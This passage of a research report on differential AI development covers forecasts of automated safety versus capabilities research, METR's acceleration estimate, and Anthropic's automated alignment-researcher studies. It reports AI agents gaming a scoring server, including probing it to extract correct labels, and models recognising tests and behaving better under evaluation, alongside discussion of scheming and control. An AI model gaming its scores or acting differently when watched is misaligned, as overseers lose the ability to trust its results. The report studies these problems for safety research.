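- removing obstacles to use, such as a poor interface, a lack of trust, or an institution that isn't ready to adopt the tool.

Each of these makes a tool available at a lower level of general capability or shortens the delay in deploying it. Giving security defenders access to a new model before its general release has a similar purpose.

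Most work to speed up useful tools doesn't require anyone's permission. One group can collect a dataset alone, but if one company delays a product, a rival may well release it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also consider speeding up useful tools more cooperative, since hardly anyone objects to it, whereas slowing a technology down burdens people who want it. Bostrom had earlier given a similar reason for looking beyond bans. Acceleration is easier to carry out, which is a good reason to begin with it, but this doesn't show that acceleration alone will be enough.

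The two authors also discuss the more ambitious option of favouring safer ways of building AI. For example, people could build agents from language models and scaffolding instead of training the whole agent end to end, because the steps of a scaffolded agent are easier to inspect. In Sandbrink's terms, this is a substitute technology. Its effects could last a long time, since later developers build on existing foundations. But competing with a method that the largest companies prefer would be expensive, and the work might speed up AI in general more than work on a single application would.

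### Restricting some capabilities and rewarding others

A second Forethought proposal uses both halves of Bostrom's principle. Most plans for an international AI project would place all frontier development under the project's control. *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues that this would also block the most helpful capabilities, and that the project should instead have a monopoly only on training runs that both exceed a set amount of computation and aim at a particularly dangerous capability. The most worrying such capability is AI research and development, including chip design, because it could set off the capabilities feedback loop and leave people little time to deal with what followed.

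Companies could still train large models for other purposes. Under one version of the rule they would need permission first, and under a looser one it would only be illegal to build a system that meaningfully improved the automation of AI research. Forethought considers this enforceable because so few companies can afford such large training runs. The project could audit a model's capabilities at intervals during training, or place its own supervisors inside the company. The law wouldn't need to define the forbidden capability perfectly, just as laws against financial fraud don't list every form of fraud.

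Governments would meanwhile reward helpful capabilities with grants, prizes or a promise to buy a system once it reached a certain standard. These capabilities include forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, negotiation and rapid education for decision-makers. Ideally, AI would become superhuman in these narrow areas, as it did in chess and Go, before more general or dangerous systems existed. Countries outside the project would benefit too, so they would have less reason to race. For example, each country gains if its rivals also have a tool that finds mutually beneficial treaties.

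Forethought warns that the rules might not cover every dangerous capability, and that someone might train a permitted model further until it had a forbidden capability. A commenter added that it would be rather difficult to define clearly which AI systems count as able to do AI research.

That line is especially problematic for alignment research, because OpenAI expects the same automated researcher to do both capabilities and safety work. A rule that barred companies from having such agents would also rule out most automated alignment researchers, unless the international project built its own. The helpful capabilities on Forethought's list would prepare people and governments for dangerous AI but do little of the technical work of aligning it.

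### When a speed-up changes anything

Changing the order of arrival works only if three things are true. The effort has to make the helpful capability arrive sooner, people have to use that capability once it exists, and it has to be separable from the dangerous capability, so that the work doesn't speed up both.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt take seriously the concern that speeding up a tool may have little lasting effect. If a charity funds a tool that companies were about to build, the companies may invest less in it, and progress returns to its old path. If AI will soon be able to do the same work cheaply, the early effort saves little. The effort may also go into a technique that stops mattering, as happened to earlier generations of translation software when deep learning arrived. They recommend choosing tools that companies neglect, or work that will be automated late because it needs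 people or slow biological experiments. A temporary lead is worth having if it comes at a critical time, though that time is hard to predict.

Adoption depends partly on interfaces and trust, but some tools will also give their owners unwelcome advice. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, Redwood Research, February 2026) discusses an AI that advises a developer on how to handle AI risk. A good adviser would sometimes have to say that the company had been reckless or should slow down. The company might ignore this advice, train the model not to give it, or avoid building a model with such good judgement. The capability would then be feasible in time but unused.

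Separability is harder to judge, because the same work can widen the capability window and still do harm elsewhere. Suppose a kind of safety assistance is two years away and the matching danger is five, so the window will last three years. A project brings the assistance forward by six months, but its discoveries also make AI more capable in general and bring the danger forward by two months. The window is now four months longer, but anyone working on a treaty that has to be in force before the danger arrives has two months less to finish it. If the project had brought the danger forward by six months too, the window would be no longer than before, and everyone else would have lost six months.

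How much that lost time matters depends on whether more effort could replace it. *A note about differential technological development* rejects the common defence that a piece of research advances capabilities but advances alignment more. It supposes that aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year projects. The other 100 go to four problems that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. In this model, someone who contributes to the parallel part but also brings powerful AI a year closer leaves one year less for the four long problems, and adding researchers cannot make up for it.

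The numbers are arbitrary, and AI labour may weaken the argument. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest that AI systems doing this work might run at perhaps 50 times human speed. At that speed, four extra months would allow almost 17 years of consecutive thinking. But faster research doesn't make legislatures vote or construction projects finish 50 times sooner.

Most of these judgements require estimating effects that haven't happened yet. A commenter on the same note complained that the idea is vague enough for researchers to reach any conclusion, and that they will tend to conclude that their own work is good on net. This is a real weakness, and Nielsen's request for independent evaluation is a reasonable response.

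### Can the skills for safety research come first?

In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), Bostrom wrote that research on brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in software, would probably produce brain-inspired AI before it produced a faithful copy. Someone who funded brain emulation as the safer route could therefore speed up the less safe one.

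A dispute in 2026 raised the same problem about the skills AI needs for safety research. Greenblatt and Stastny consider a stage at which people defer almost completely to AI systems, which would build and align their own successors, handle risks from other AI projects and make strategic decisions. The researchers call this very risky and would much prefer more time. But they expect that rushed developers may have no better option, and they think it is safest to hand over to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires.

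That minimum depends on which skills the systems have. AI companies will train models to write code and run experiments anyway. They have less commercial reason to make them good at the parts of safety research whose answers nobody can quickly check, such as clarifying a confused concept, anticipating a new kind of failure or choosing a strategy with little evidence. A model might therefore become superhuman at AI development while still poor at these. Greenblatt and Stastny want AI to become able to fully automate safety work earlier, relative to when more dangerous capabilities arrive.

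They give several reasons. The handover would happen while AI was weaker in other respects, especially at reasoning that people can't read, a skill that makes hidden misalignment more likely. The systems would have more time before other risks arrived, and they would work faster because they would spend less time stuck on whatever they were worst at.

Developers could use fairly ordinary methods, such as training models on forecasting, on games with uncertain rules, or on some kinds of research judgement. These require good thinking under uncertainty, and people can still score the results. Developers could also pay experts for data and feedback on conceptual problems, and test which kinds of training improve the skills they want and do more of those.

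In July 2026 a critic praised the pair for stating the trade-off openly but raised objections to this proposal and others like it. The first is that the same weaknesses also hold back AI development. Models that reason badly about messy questions, or are unreliable where there is no answer key, are worse at capabilities research too. Narrow improvements also tend to spread to other tasks. Training on logic puzzles, for example, has improved models' scores on unrelated mathematics tests. Asking a model to "think step by step" helped lead to the reasoning models that moved the whole field forward, though it had looked like a minor trick for getting better answers.

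Greenblatt and Stastny had accepted part of this in advance, writing that some general acceleration may be unavoidable. They use that risk to choose which skills to improve. Making models more generally useful would clearly speed up AI progress, so they see little value in working on it, except perhaps very late and when there is nothing better to do. They also advise against training models early to run enormous projects over long periods. Safety work will eventually need that ability, but until then it would mostly help companies automate capabilities research. They favour narrower targets, such as philosophical skill and good judgement, or mathematical proof if a particular safety approach depends on it.

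The critic doubts that philosophy is narrow enough, because a model may not be able to improve at it without improving at messy thinking in general. Even if a technique improved only philosophy, somebody else could apply the same technique to research. Greenblatt and Stastny's own plan makes this doubt harder to dismiss. They want to train models on tasks that people can score and have the skill carry over to safety questions that people can't score, and they think substantial transfer between different kinds of training is very likely by then. A skill that transferred from forecasting to alignment strategy would probably transfer to AI development too.

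Still, the critic's examples show that skills spread, but they don't show that those skills help both kinds of research equally. The proposal depends only on the weaker claim that a lack of conceptual skill limits alignment research more than capabilities research. Greenblatt and Stastny offer some support for this claim by noting that people can often test a small improvement in capability by itself. The critic agrees that alignment appears to need more conceptual breakthroughs, and would view the idea more favourably if someone improved a narrow skill in a language model by a method that didn't work in other areas. Developers could look for such cases by measuring progress on both safety tasks and AI research tasks whenever they try a new kind of training.

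The critic's second objection concerns plans that need calendar time, such as campaigning for a pause, raising money for a new alignment technique or building technology to verify how countries use computing power. Better AI wouldn't obviously help the campaigners, because AI companies have the most computing power and the best models, and would probably use them to lobby for something else. In partial reply, Greenblatt and Stastny say they also value time highly, and they expect the AI systems that take over safety work to gain more of it, for instance by coordinating with rivals. But that extra time would come too late for plans that have to succeed before the handover.

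The third objection is that a lack of trust will delay the handover more than a lack of skill. Current models flatter their users, are sometimes dishonest and depart from their developers' guidelines, and nobody knows how to prevent this reliably. Larger models will probably acquire the missing skills anyway. People who want AI to do alignment research might therefore do better to work on alignment directly, which has fewer side effects. For example, they could make models less able to tell when somebody is testing them.

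The two sides disagree less about the importance of trust than they first appear to. Greenblatt and Stastny mostly set scheming aside in their proposal, assuming that other work deals with it, but they think most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with months to spare would come from scheming. On the default path, where skill matters much more, they think somewhat more of the risk would come from systems that aren't scheming but are not aligned, wise or competent enough for the job.

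Greenblatt and Stastny also answer the claim that the skills will come anyway. If developers wait for good judgement to emerge from scale alone, the first model that has it will be far more capable in other ways, which makes it harder to oversee and more likely to scheme undetected. Developing the skill earlier would let people hand over to a weaker model that they have better reason to trust. This is the best argument for the proposal, though it fails if good judgement requires a very general ability to learn. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that it doesn't, but they are not confident, and they admit they have no solution if any AI fit for the job would already be extremely powerful.

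A reader who commented on *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* suggested that people could do most of the high-level planning and leave the implementation to the AI, which would then need less of the judgement that is hardest to train and check. The reader also asked why much of the testing work couldn't happen ahead of time. Tests of conceptual skill would show developers when a handover was becoming possible. The tests carry some risk, because developers tend to train towards whatever they can measure, but they don't by themselves make any model more capable.

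## Whether AI speeds up capabilities research before safety research

Greenblatt and Stastny want models to learn safety research skills early because they expect that companies will, by default, train AI development skills first. If they are right, the capability window will shrink while people are still trying to use it, because faster capabilities research means AI will reach every danger threshold sooner.

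### Two versions of the early 2030s

In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Jan Wehner describes two scenarios. In the first, AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast in 2030, so a single year brings as much progress as 2015 to 2025 did. Alignment research doesn't speed up much until 2032, because it depends on new concepts and gets little clear feedback. In the second, AI can contribute to many areas of AI research by 2030, but capabilities progress comes mostly from increases in computing power, so the extra labour makes little difference to it. AI doesn't accelerate capabilities research until 2032, by which time people have solved key problems in alignment theory and interpretability.

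Both scenarios contain the same two-year gap. In the first, if capabilities research runs steadily at ten times the old pace, those two years produce twenty years' worth of capabilities progress but not much more than two years' worth of alignment progress.

Capabilities progress might not be steady, because of a feedback loop in which AI helps improve AI. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, models this loop with the equation dC/dt = kC, where C is AI's ability to do AI research. If C grows in proportion to its current level, as the equation assumes, its growth is exponential. Human-driven research lacks this loop because human researchers don't get smarter or faster as their field advances. The feedback loop for safety research is less direct, because a safety result speeds up later work mainly by letting people use a more capable AI. Lermen's equation leaves out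 slow experiments, limited data, hardware shortages and the tendency for good ideas to get harder to find, and he acknowledges that some researchers expect these to prevent explosive growth.

Carlsmith expects that any AI capable of causing humanity to lose control would also be capable of alignment research at the level of top human experts. A rogue AI would probably have to solve the alignment problem for itself eventually. So for at least some period before control is lost, somebody will probably have an AI that could do this research. We can't tell from this argument how long that period would last.

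### Scoring ten areas of research

Wehner forecasts the order in which areas of AI research will become ten times as fast as they are today, but not the dates. He chose five safety areas and five capabilities areas and scored each from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with a higher score meaning that AI should speed up the area more easily. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT also scored the areas. Wehner's scores count for five-eighths of each combined score and the AI models' scores for three-eighths. He then took a weighted average across the factors, using weights he chose himself.

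| Research area | Group | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding | Capabilities | 7.35 |
| Efficiency of training and running models | Capabilities | 7.09 |
| Generating and selecting training data | Capabilities | 6.22 |
| Post-training (shaping a model after its initial training) | Capabilities | 6.21 |
| Testing models for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 5.93 |
| AI control (preventing harm even from a scheming model) | Safety | 5.78 |
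| Interpretability | Safety | 5.53 |
| Pre-training algorithms (for the initial training) | Capabilities | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight (using AI to help people judge AI's work) | Safety | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 4.04 |

The safety areas average 5.21 and the capabilities areas 6.45. The scores aren't in units of time, so the gap of 1.24 could mean a few months or several years. Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers to take it lightly.

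Interpretability shows how the scoring works. Multiplying each of its seven scores by the factor's weight, and dividing the total by the sum of the weights, gives

(1.0 × 7.62 + 1.5 × 4.56 + 0.2 × 4.88 + 2.5 × 3.88 + 2.5 × 7.88 + 0.4 × 2.00 + 0.5 × 3.88) ÷ 8.6 = 5.53.

The same arithmetic can show where the gap between the two groups comes from. The averages and the last column below are this report's calculations from Wehner's scores.

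| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | +0.01 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | +0.38 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | +0.08 |
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | +1.18 |
| Limited by labour more than by computing power | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −1.05 |
| Little exposure to scheming | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | +0.34 |
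| Economic incentive | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | +0.30 |

Feedback quality accounts for nearly the whole gap. Without it, safety averages 5.94 and capabilities 6.02, which is effectively a tie for a method based on rough judgements. Wehner also says feedback influences his view most.

The computing-power factor matters almost as much, in the other direction. Extra AI labour does less for a field held back by a lack of computing power, and Wehner thinks this is much more often true of capabilities research. Without this factor, the averages are 4.03 and 7.27. If its weight were doubled, they would be 5.85 and 6.00. The forecast therefore depends mainly on the relative weights of two judgements, which Wehner weighted equally, though he is quite uncertain about the weights.

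Safety research might also lose its advantage in computing power. Carlsmith notes that if ordinary pre-training produced scheming models, researchers might have to try many different forms of pre-training, which would quickly become expensive. Giving the safety areas the same computing-power score as the capabilities areas would widen the gap to about 2.3.

A commenter criticized the forecast because its result seemed to depend mostly on scheming, but withdrew the criticism after noticing how little weight that factor had. Without the scheming factor, the comparison is 5.40 to 6.34. Wehner had already halved the factor's weight because he didn't know whether scheming would be a problem.

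### Whether capabilities research keeps its better feedback

The same commenter's more serious objection was that AI will at some point be excellent at tasks that take hours but still fail at tasks that take months, a stage the commenter thinks capabilities researchers will find much harder to work in than safety researchers will. Wehner, who had scored the two groups almost equally on task length, replied that he was happy to defer on this and asked why capabilities research should involve longer tasks.

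The commenter's answer was that capabilities researchers have to measure capability. Once a model does well at most tasks that take a week, the obvious way to test a better model is to give it harder tasks, which takes a long time. Researchers then have to speed up the test or find a quicker substitute. Pre-training already has one in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Work on efficiency mostly avoids the problem because it holds capability constant. In the other three areas, the problem will get worse as models improve. The commenter concluded that the point belonged under feedback quality after all, which is the factor that decides the forecast.

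If feedback in those three areas (post-training, training data and scaffolding) became as poor as the safety average, the capabilities average would fall from 6.45 to 5.83, which would halve the gap.

Safety research has its own version of the problem. The natural way to find out whether an AI is aligned or merely waiting for an opportunity would be to let it gain enough power to take over and see what it does. The commenter acknowledged this, but pointed out that nobody could ever have run that test, and that many of the substitutes safety researchers use are quick. Still, a low feedback score for safety research seems right as long as nobody knows whether those substitutes are any good.

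Ben West, who works on generating data, suggested another factor that Wehner had left out. In some fields, a large quantity of mediocre work is valuable. A hundred mediocre ideas for improving pre-training are probably not much use, but control researchers can learn a lot from many examples of an attacker hiding a flaw in code, even if they would fool only amateurs. Wehner agreed that this favours AI control and thought it would also help with testing for dangerous capabilities, but he didn't think it changed his conclusion.

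### Scores, experiments and arguments

Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" research, people try to improve a clear quantity, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text. Ordinary empirical science has no single number, but people can run experiments, compare interpretations and test the predictions that follow. In conceptual research, people have neither a number nor experiments to rely on, so they think and argue about a question and come to a view without ever seeing the answer.

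Capabilities research benefits from an unusual number of good metrics, but researchers also need to choose experiments and interpret odd results, as in any empirical science. Alignment research includes both kinds of work. Researchers can measure how often a model cheats on its tasks and try to lower the rate, and much interpretability work looks like ordinary experimental science. But alignment research also includes largely conceptual work, such as identifying new threats, planning an overall strategy and deciding whether a body of evidence shows that a system is safe.

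This suggests that AI could speed up parts of safety research about as early as comparable capabilities work, with conceptual research following later. Wehner's scores fit this pattern, with dangerous-capability testing and AI control almost two points higher than alignment theory. An average for all safety research hides these differences in timing, and a developer could mistake many good experiments for progress on the whole problem.

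Carlsmith thinks experimental work can help with the rest of safety research. Automated researchers could test many ways of using AI to evaluate difficult arguments, including ways people haven't thought of, and could study whether models that behave well on checkable tasks also behave well on uncheckable ones. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI alignment researcher as good as the top human researchers without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Bowkis and colleagues' warning about undetected errors still applies, because somebody has to combine the experimental results into an overall judgement about safety.

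He also takes some comfort from the fact that poor evaluation slows down other work. Models already cheat on the kinds of coding tasks that capabilities research requires, and a model that flatters its users could just as easily endorse a bad plan for building more capable AI. Companies also want AI to design products and do biology, so they have strong commercial reasons to get better at evaluating work that has no simple score. Some of the evaluation methods they develop should transfer to alignment. But if AI automates capabilities research well before it automates science more broadly, those methods could arrive when little time is left, and the models people then want to rely on will be more likely to scheme.

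Lermen is more pessimistic. He argues that capabilities research has metrics that are hard to fake, citing SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The best publicly reported score rose from around 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Lermen overstates the contrast with safety research, because a model can sometimes get a high score by cheating on problems it can't solve.

His point about alignment tests is stronger. A model may behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. When Anthropic tested its Mythos Preview model, probes of the model's internal computations detected this kind of awareness in 29% of transcripts, though the model mentioned it in only about 1%. Suppressing the internal signal modestly increased misaligned behaviour. A researcher who optimised only the test score could end up with a model that was better at recognising tests.

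Lermen also argues that AI researchers could produce far more text than people can read. He supposes that 10,000 of them each produce 1,000 tokens, or small chunks of text, per second. Together they would produce about a trillion tokens a day, while 1,000 people reading full time could read roughly 100 million words. People would need AI to summarise or check nearly everything, but a trustworthy AI checker is one of the things alignment research is supposed to produce. Capabilities researchers would have as much text to deal with, but they can ignore most of it and look at which changes improved the scores.

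### The safety tax

Even a moderate difference in speed can change how much effort a developer has to put into safety. People in the field call the extra investment needed to make a technology safe its safety tax. The size of the tax depends on how powerful the technology is and how confident people want to be that it is safe. Advances in most technologies, such as solar panels, have little effect on people's ability to make that investment, but advances in AI could make researchers more productive and treaties easier to negotiate. The order in which AI automates different kinds of work therefore affects both the size of the tax and people's ability to meet it.

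In a hypothetical example, a developer has 120 researchers. Reaching the next level of capability takes 80 researcher-years of capabilities work, and making that level safe takes 40 researcher-years of safety work. The developer wants to finish both at the same time.

| AI help | Capabilities work left for people (researcher-years) | Safety work left for people (researcher-years) | Staff needed on safety | Time to finish |
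|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 40 | 33% | 12 months |
| Capabilities work goes four times as fast | 20 | 40 | 67% | 6 months |
| Safety work goes four times as fast | 80 | 10 | 11% | 9 months |
| Both go four times as fast | 20 | 10 | 33% | 3 months |

When AI speeds up only capabilities work, the developer has to move a third of its staff to safety to keep safety work in step with capabilities work. If it doesn't move them, it reaches the next level in three months but needs twelve to make that level safe. For those nine months, it has to hold off building the new model, build it but not use it, or accept the risk. If a competitor doesn't wait, the developer loses ground by making either of the first two choices.

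The tax probably varies a lot as AI improves. For existential risk, it may be fairly low while AI is only about as good as people at research and strategy, because such a system would struggle to build an independent power base or hide a large research operation. It may be low again once the technology is mature and people understand well how to build safe systems. On this view, the tax peaks in between, when AI is mildly to moderately superhuman.

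Automation could also be most uneven across fields during that middle period. Before it, people do most of the automating, so no field can get very far ahead. After it, AI could automate any kind of research well, and the balance would depend mainly on where people directed their computing power. The unevenness is more likely to favour capabilities research, which has better metrics, though it could favour safety research instead. AI that helps people coordinate would be especially useful before the peak, when developers still have time to agree to accept a high tax. Harms such as cyberattacks don't require superhuman AI, so their peaks could come much earlier.

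### What METR found at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, published evidence about the speed of capabilities research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised by a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3.

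The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the recent growth look faster than it was. Alternatively, its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

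METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

The acceleration surprised several people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Wehner cites an earlier survey in which domain experts gave a 20% chance that AI research would be going three times as fast by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave an 8% chance.

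Doubling the overall pace requires a much larger boost to researchers, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If each normally contributes half the growth and compute keeps its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. She is on METR's staff but didn't work on the assessment, which she reads as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress.

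Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, and she notes that staff informally report about twelve times. The staff figure only weakly supports her estimate. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

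None of this measures the speed of safety research, but Cotra's model helps show what safety research would need to keep up. Suppose that in some area of safety, labour matters much more than computing power, so that progress is proportional to labour raised to the power of 0.8 (an invented figure) instead of 0.5. In this model, a tenfold boost to labour makes capabilities research 3.2 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The safety area would speed up as much with only a 4.2-fold boost, so AI could be less than half as useful to safety researchers without that area falling behind.

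AI could plausibly speed up safety work such as building tests or running attacks on models, and Anthropic's automated researchers have already beaten people on one well-defined alignment problem. There is no good estimate of how much AI helps with conceptual work, where it is hard to tell whether a result is right.

Whether safety research keeps pace with capabilities research also depends on how much labour and computing power developers give to safety. METR planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between the two, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to safety in 2023, but its superalignment team reportedly never received close to that share.

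Wehner would like companies to commit a fixed share of computing power to automated safety research, and to use each new model for safety work for, say, a month before using it to improve capabilities. He is more hopeful about measures that outsiders can take without a company's permission, such as building research tools and turning vague safety problems into ones with measurable results. By his scores, better feedback would make the most difference. If safety research had equally good feedback, its average score would rise from 5.21 to 6.39, close to capabilities research's 6.45. A month's priority access would do less. In the example with 120 researchers, it would shorten the nine-month delay to eight months if the developer left a third of them on safety.

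## What automated alignment researchers have achieved

Wehner's scores suggest that safety research will lag mainly because its results are hard to measure. Twice in 2026, Anthropic gave teams of AI agents alignment problems with measurable results, and both times the agents scored higher than the people Anthropic compared them with.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

The first study, from April, was on weak-to-strong supervision, a problem that OpenAI's superalignment team had worked on. People may one day have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. Nobody can run that experiment yet, so researchers use a small model in place of the people and a larger model in place of the smarter AI. The small model, or weak teacher, labels training examples and gets many of them wrong. The larger model, or strong student, trains on those labels. The goal is for the student to perform as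 well as it would have with correct labels, instead of learning the teacher's mistakes.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score with the teacher's labels − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct labels, the gap is 20 points. A student that reaches 75% when trained on the teacher's labels has recovered 15 of those points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

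The teacher was a model with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23.

The team then set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the same problem. Each agent had its own workspace and could use a shared forum, a shared store of code and a remote server that scored its predictions. The agents came up with ideas, ran experiments, analysed the results and read one another's findings. After five days and 800 agent-hours, their best method had a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

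The agents did best with a little direction. The researchers gave each one a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as trying interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though Anthropic reports that they still reached almost three times the human score. The agents also did worse when given a fixed workflow. Those that could choose their own steps tested an idea with a small experiment before committing to a full training run.

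This is only a rough comparison between people and AI. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' time. The agents could also submit predictions to the scoring server without limit, which let them fit their methods to the test.

### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

Testing the methods on new tasks is a better check. Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had developed on the chat data and applied them to judging solutions to mathematics and coding problems. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was about double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

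The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78. The method estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each example, then corrects the labels using the larger model's own preferences. It improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. On the production data, the model's preferences were too weak to correct much. The researchers suspect they measured those preferences too crudely, because they only had the model choose between A and B without reasoning first.

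One failed attempt with one method is weak evidence against automated research, but it fits a pattern the researchers saw throughout. The agents were very good at exploiting quirks of the particular models and data they were given.

### How the agents gamed the score

Some of what the agents exploited had nothing to do with weak-to-strong supervision:

- On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student pick that answer every time.
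- On coding, agents ran the programs against tests to see which ones worked. They also grouped programs by the AI model that had written them and worked out which groups contained more errors.
- Agents repeated training with many random seeds (numbers that fix the chance elements of a run), kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.
- Agents extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing a single prediction and seeing whether the PGR went up. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

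None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten over hundreds of hours. Some of the shortcuts in mathematics and coding even worked on the harder problems meant to test whether a method generalised. The team therefore ran the search on chat data and used mathematics and coding only as a check afterwards.

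Anthropic was able to catch and disqualify the entries in which agents cheated, partly because people could still follow what the agents had done. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent inventing them. This gives some support to OpenAI's 2022 claim that judging research is easier than producing it, at least where there is a score to start from. Wen and colleagues don't expect this advantage to last if developers train agents only on results, because that training wouldn't reward agents for keeping their ideas understandable.

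### Ten alignment failures

The second study, from August, was much broader. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, tested whether agents could train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models (2 to 7 billion parameters).

For each failure, four AI "librarians" first surveyed the published methods. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. On each attempt, an agent chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. The paper was final before the score came in, so the agent couldn't invent a justification afterwards. A monitoring model read the code and blocked any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

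On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. If a method achieves 80% of the possible improvement on one benchmark and 5% on another, the ordinary average is 42.5% but the geometric mean is only 20%. A method scores zero if there is any benchmark it fails to improve.

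| Failure | What the model does wrong | Improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it reads | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | 60% |
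| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Does harm to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. These methods also reduced bad behaviour in almost every test with Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through adversarial conversations.

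Using several benchmarks at once seems to have been essential. When Chen and colleagues had a team work on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that benchmark. The same method did well on one related benchmark but achieved 2% and −12% on two others. Three more teams each worked on a single benchmark for harmful requests, and on average their best methods barely changed the results on benchmarks the teams hadn't seen.

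Beyond some point, higher-ranked methods also stopped making the model much safer. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 on Petri's ten-point scale, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking lowered this to 5.4, and the winning method lowered it to 5.7. For prompt injection, the middle method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winner lowered it to 2.1. The researchers examined only these two failures, so they can't say whether progress had stopped or just slowed.

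The fixes also had side effects. The study rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but its tests could not detect drops smaller than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods reduced the model's skill at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

In a longer experiment, twelve agents spent a week trying to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The best method that passed every check scored 22% on a combined measure of improvement. Another scored 48% and would have won on score alone, but the researchers rejected it because it made the model refuse more harmless requests. The same problem was involved in 69 of the 73 rejections in that run.

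### The comparison with 28 researchers

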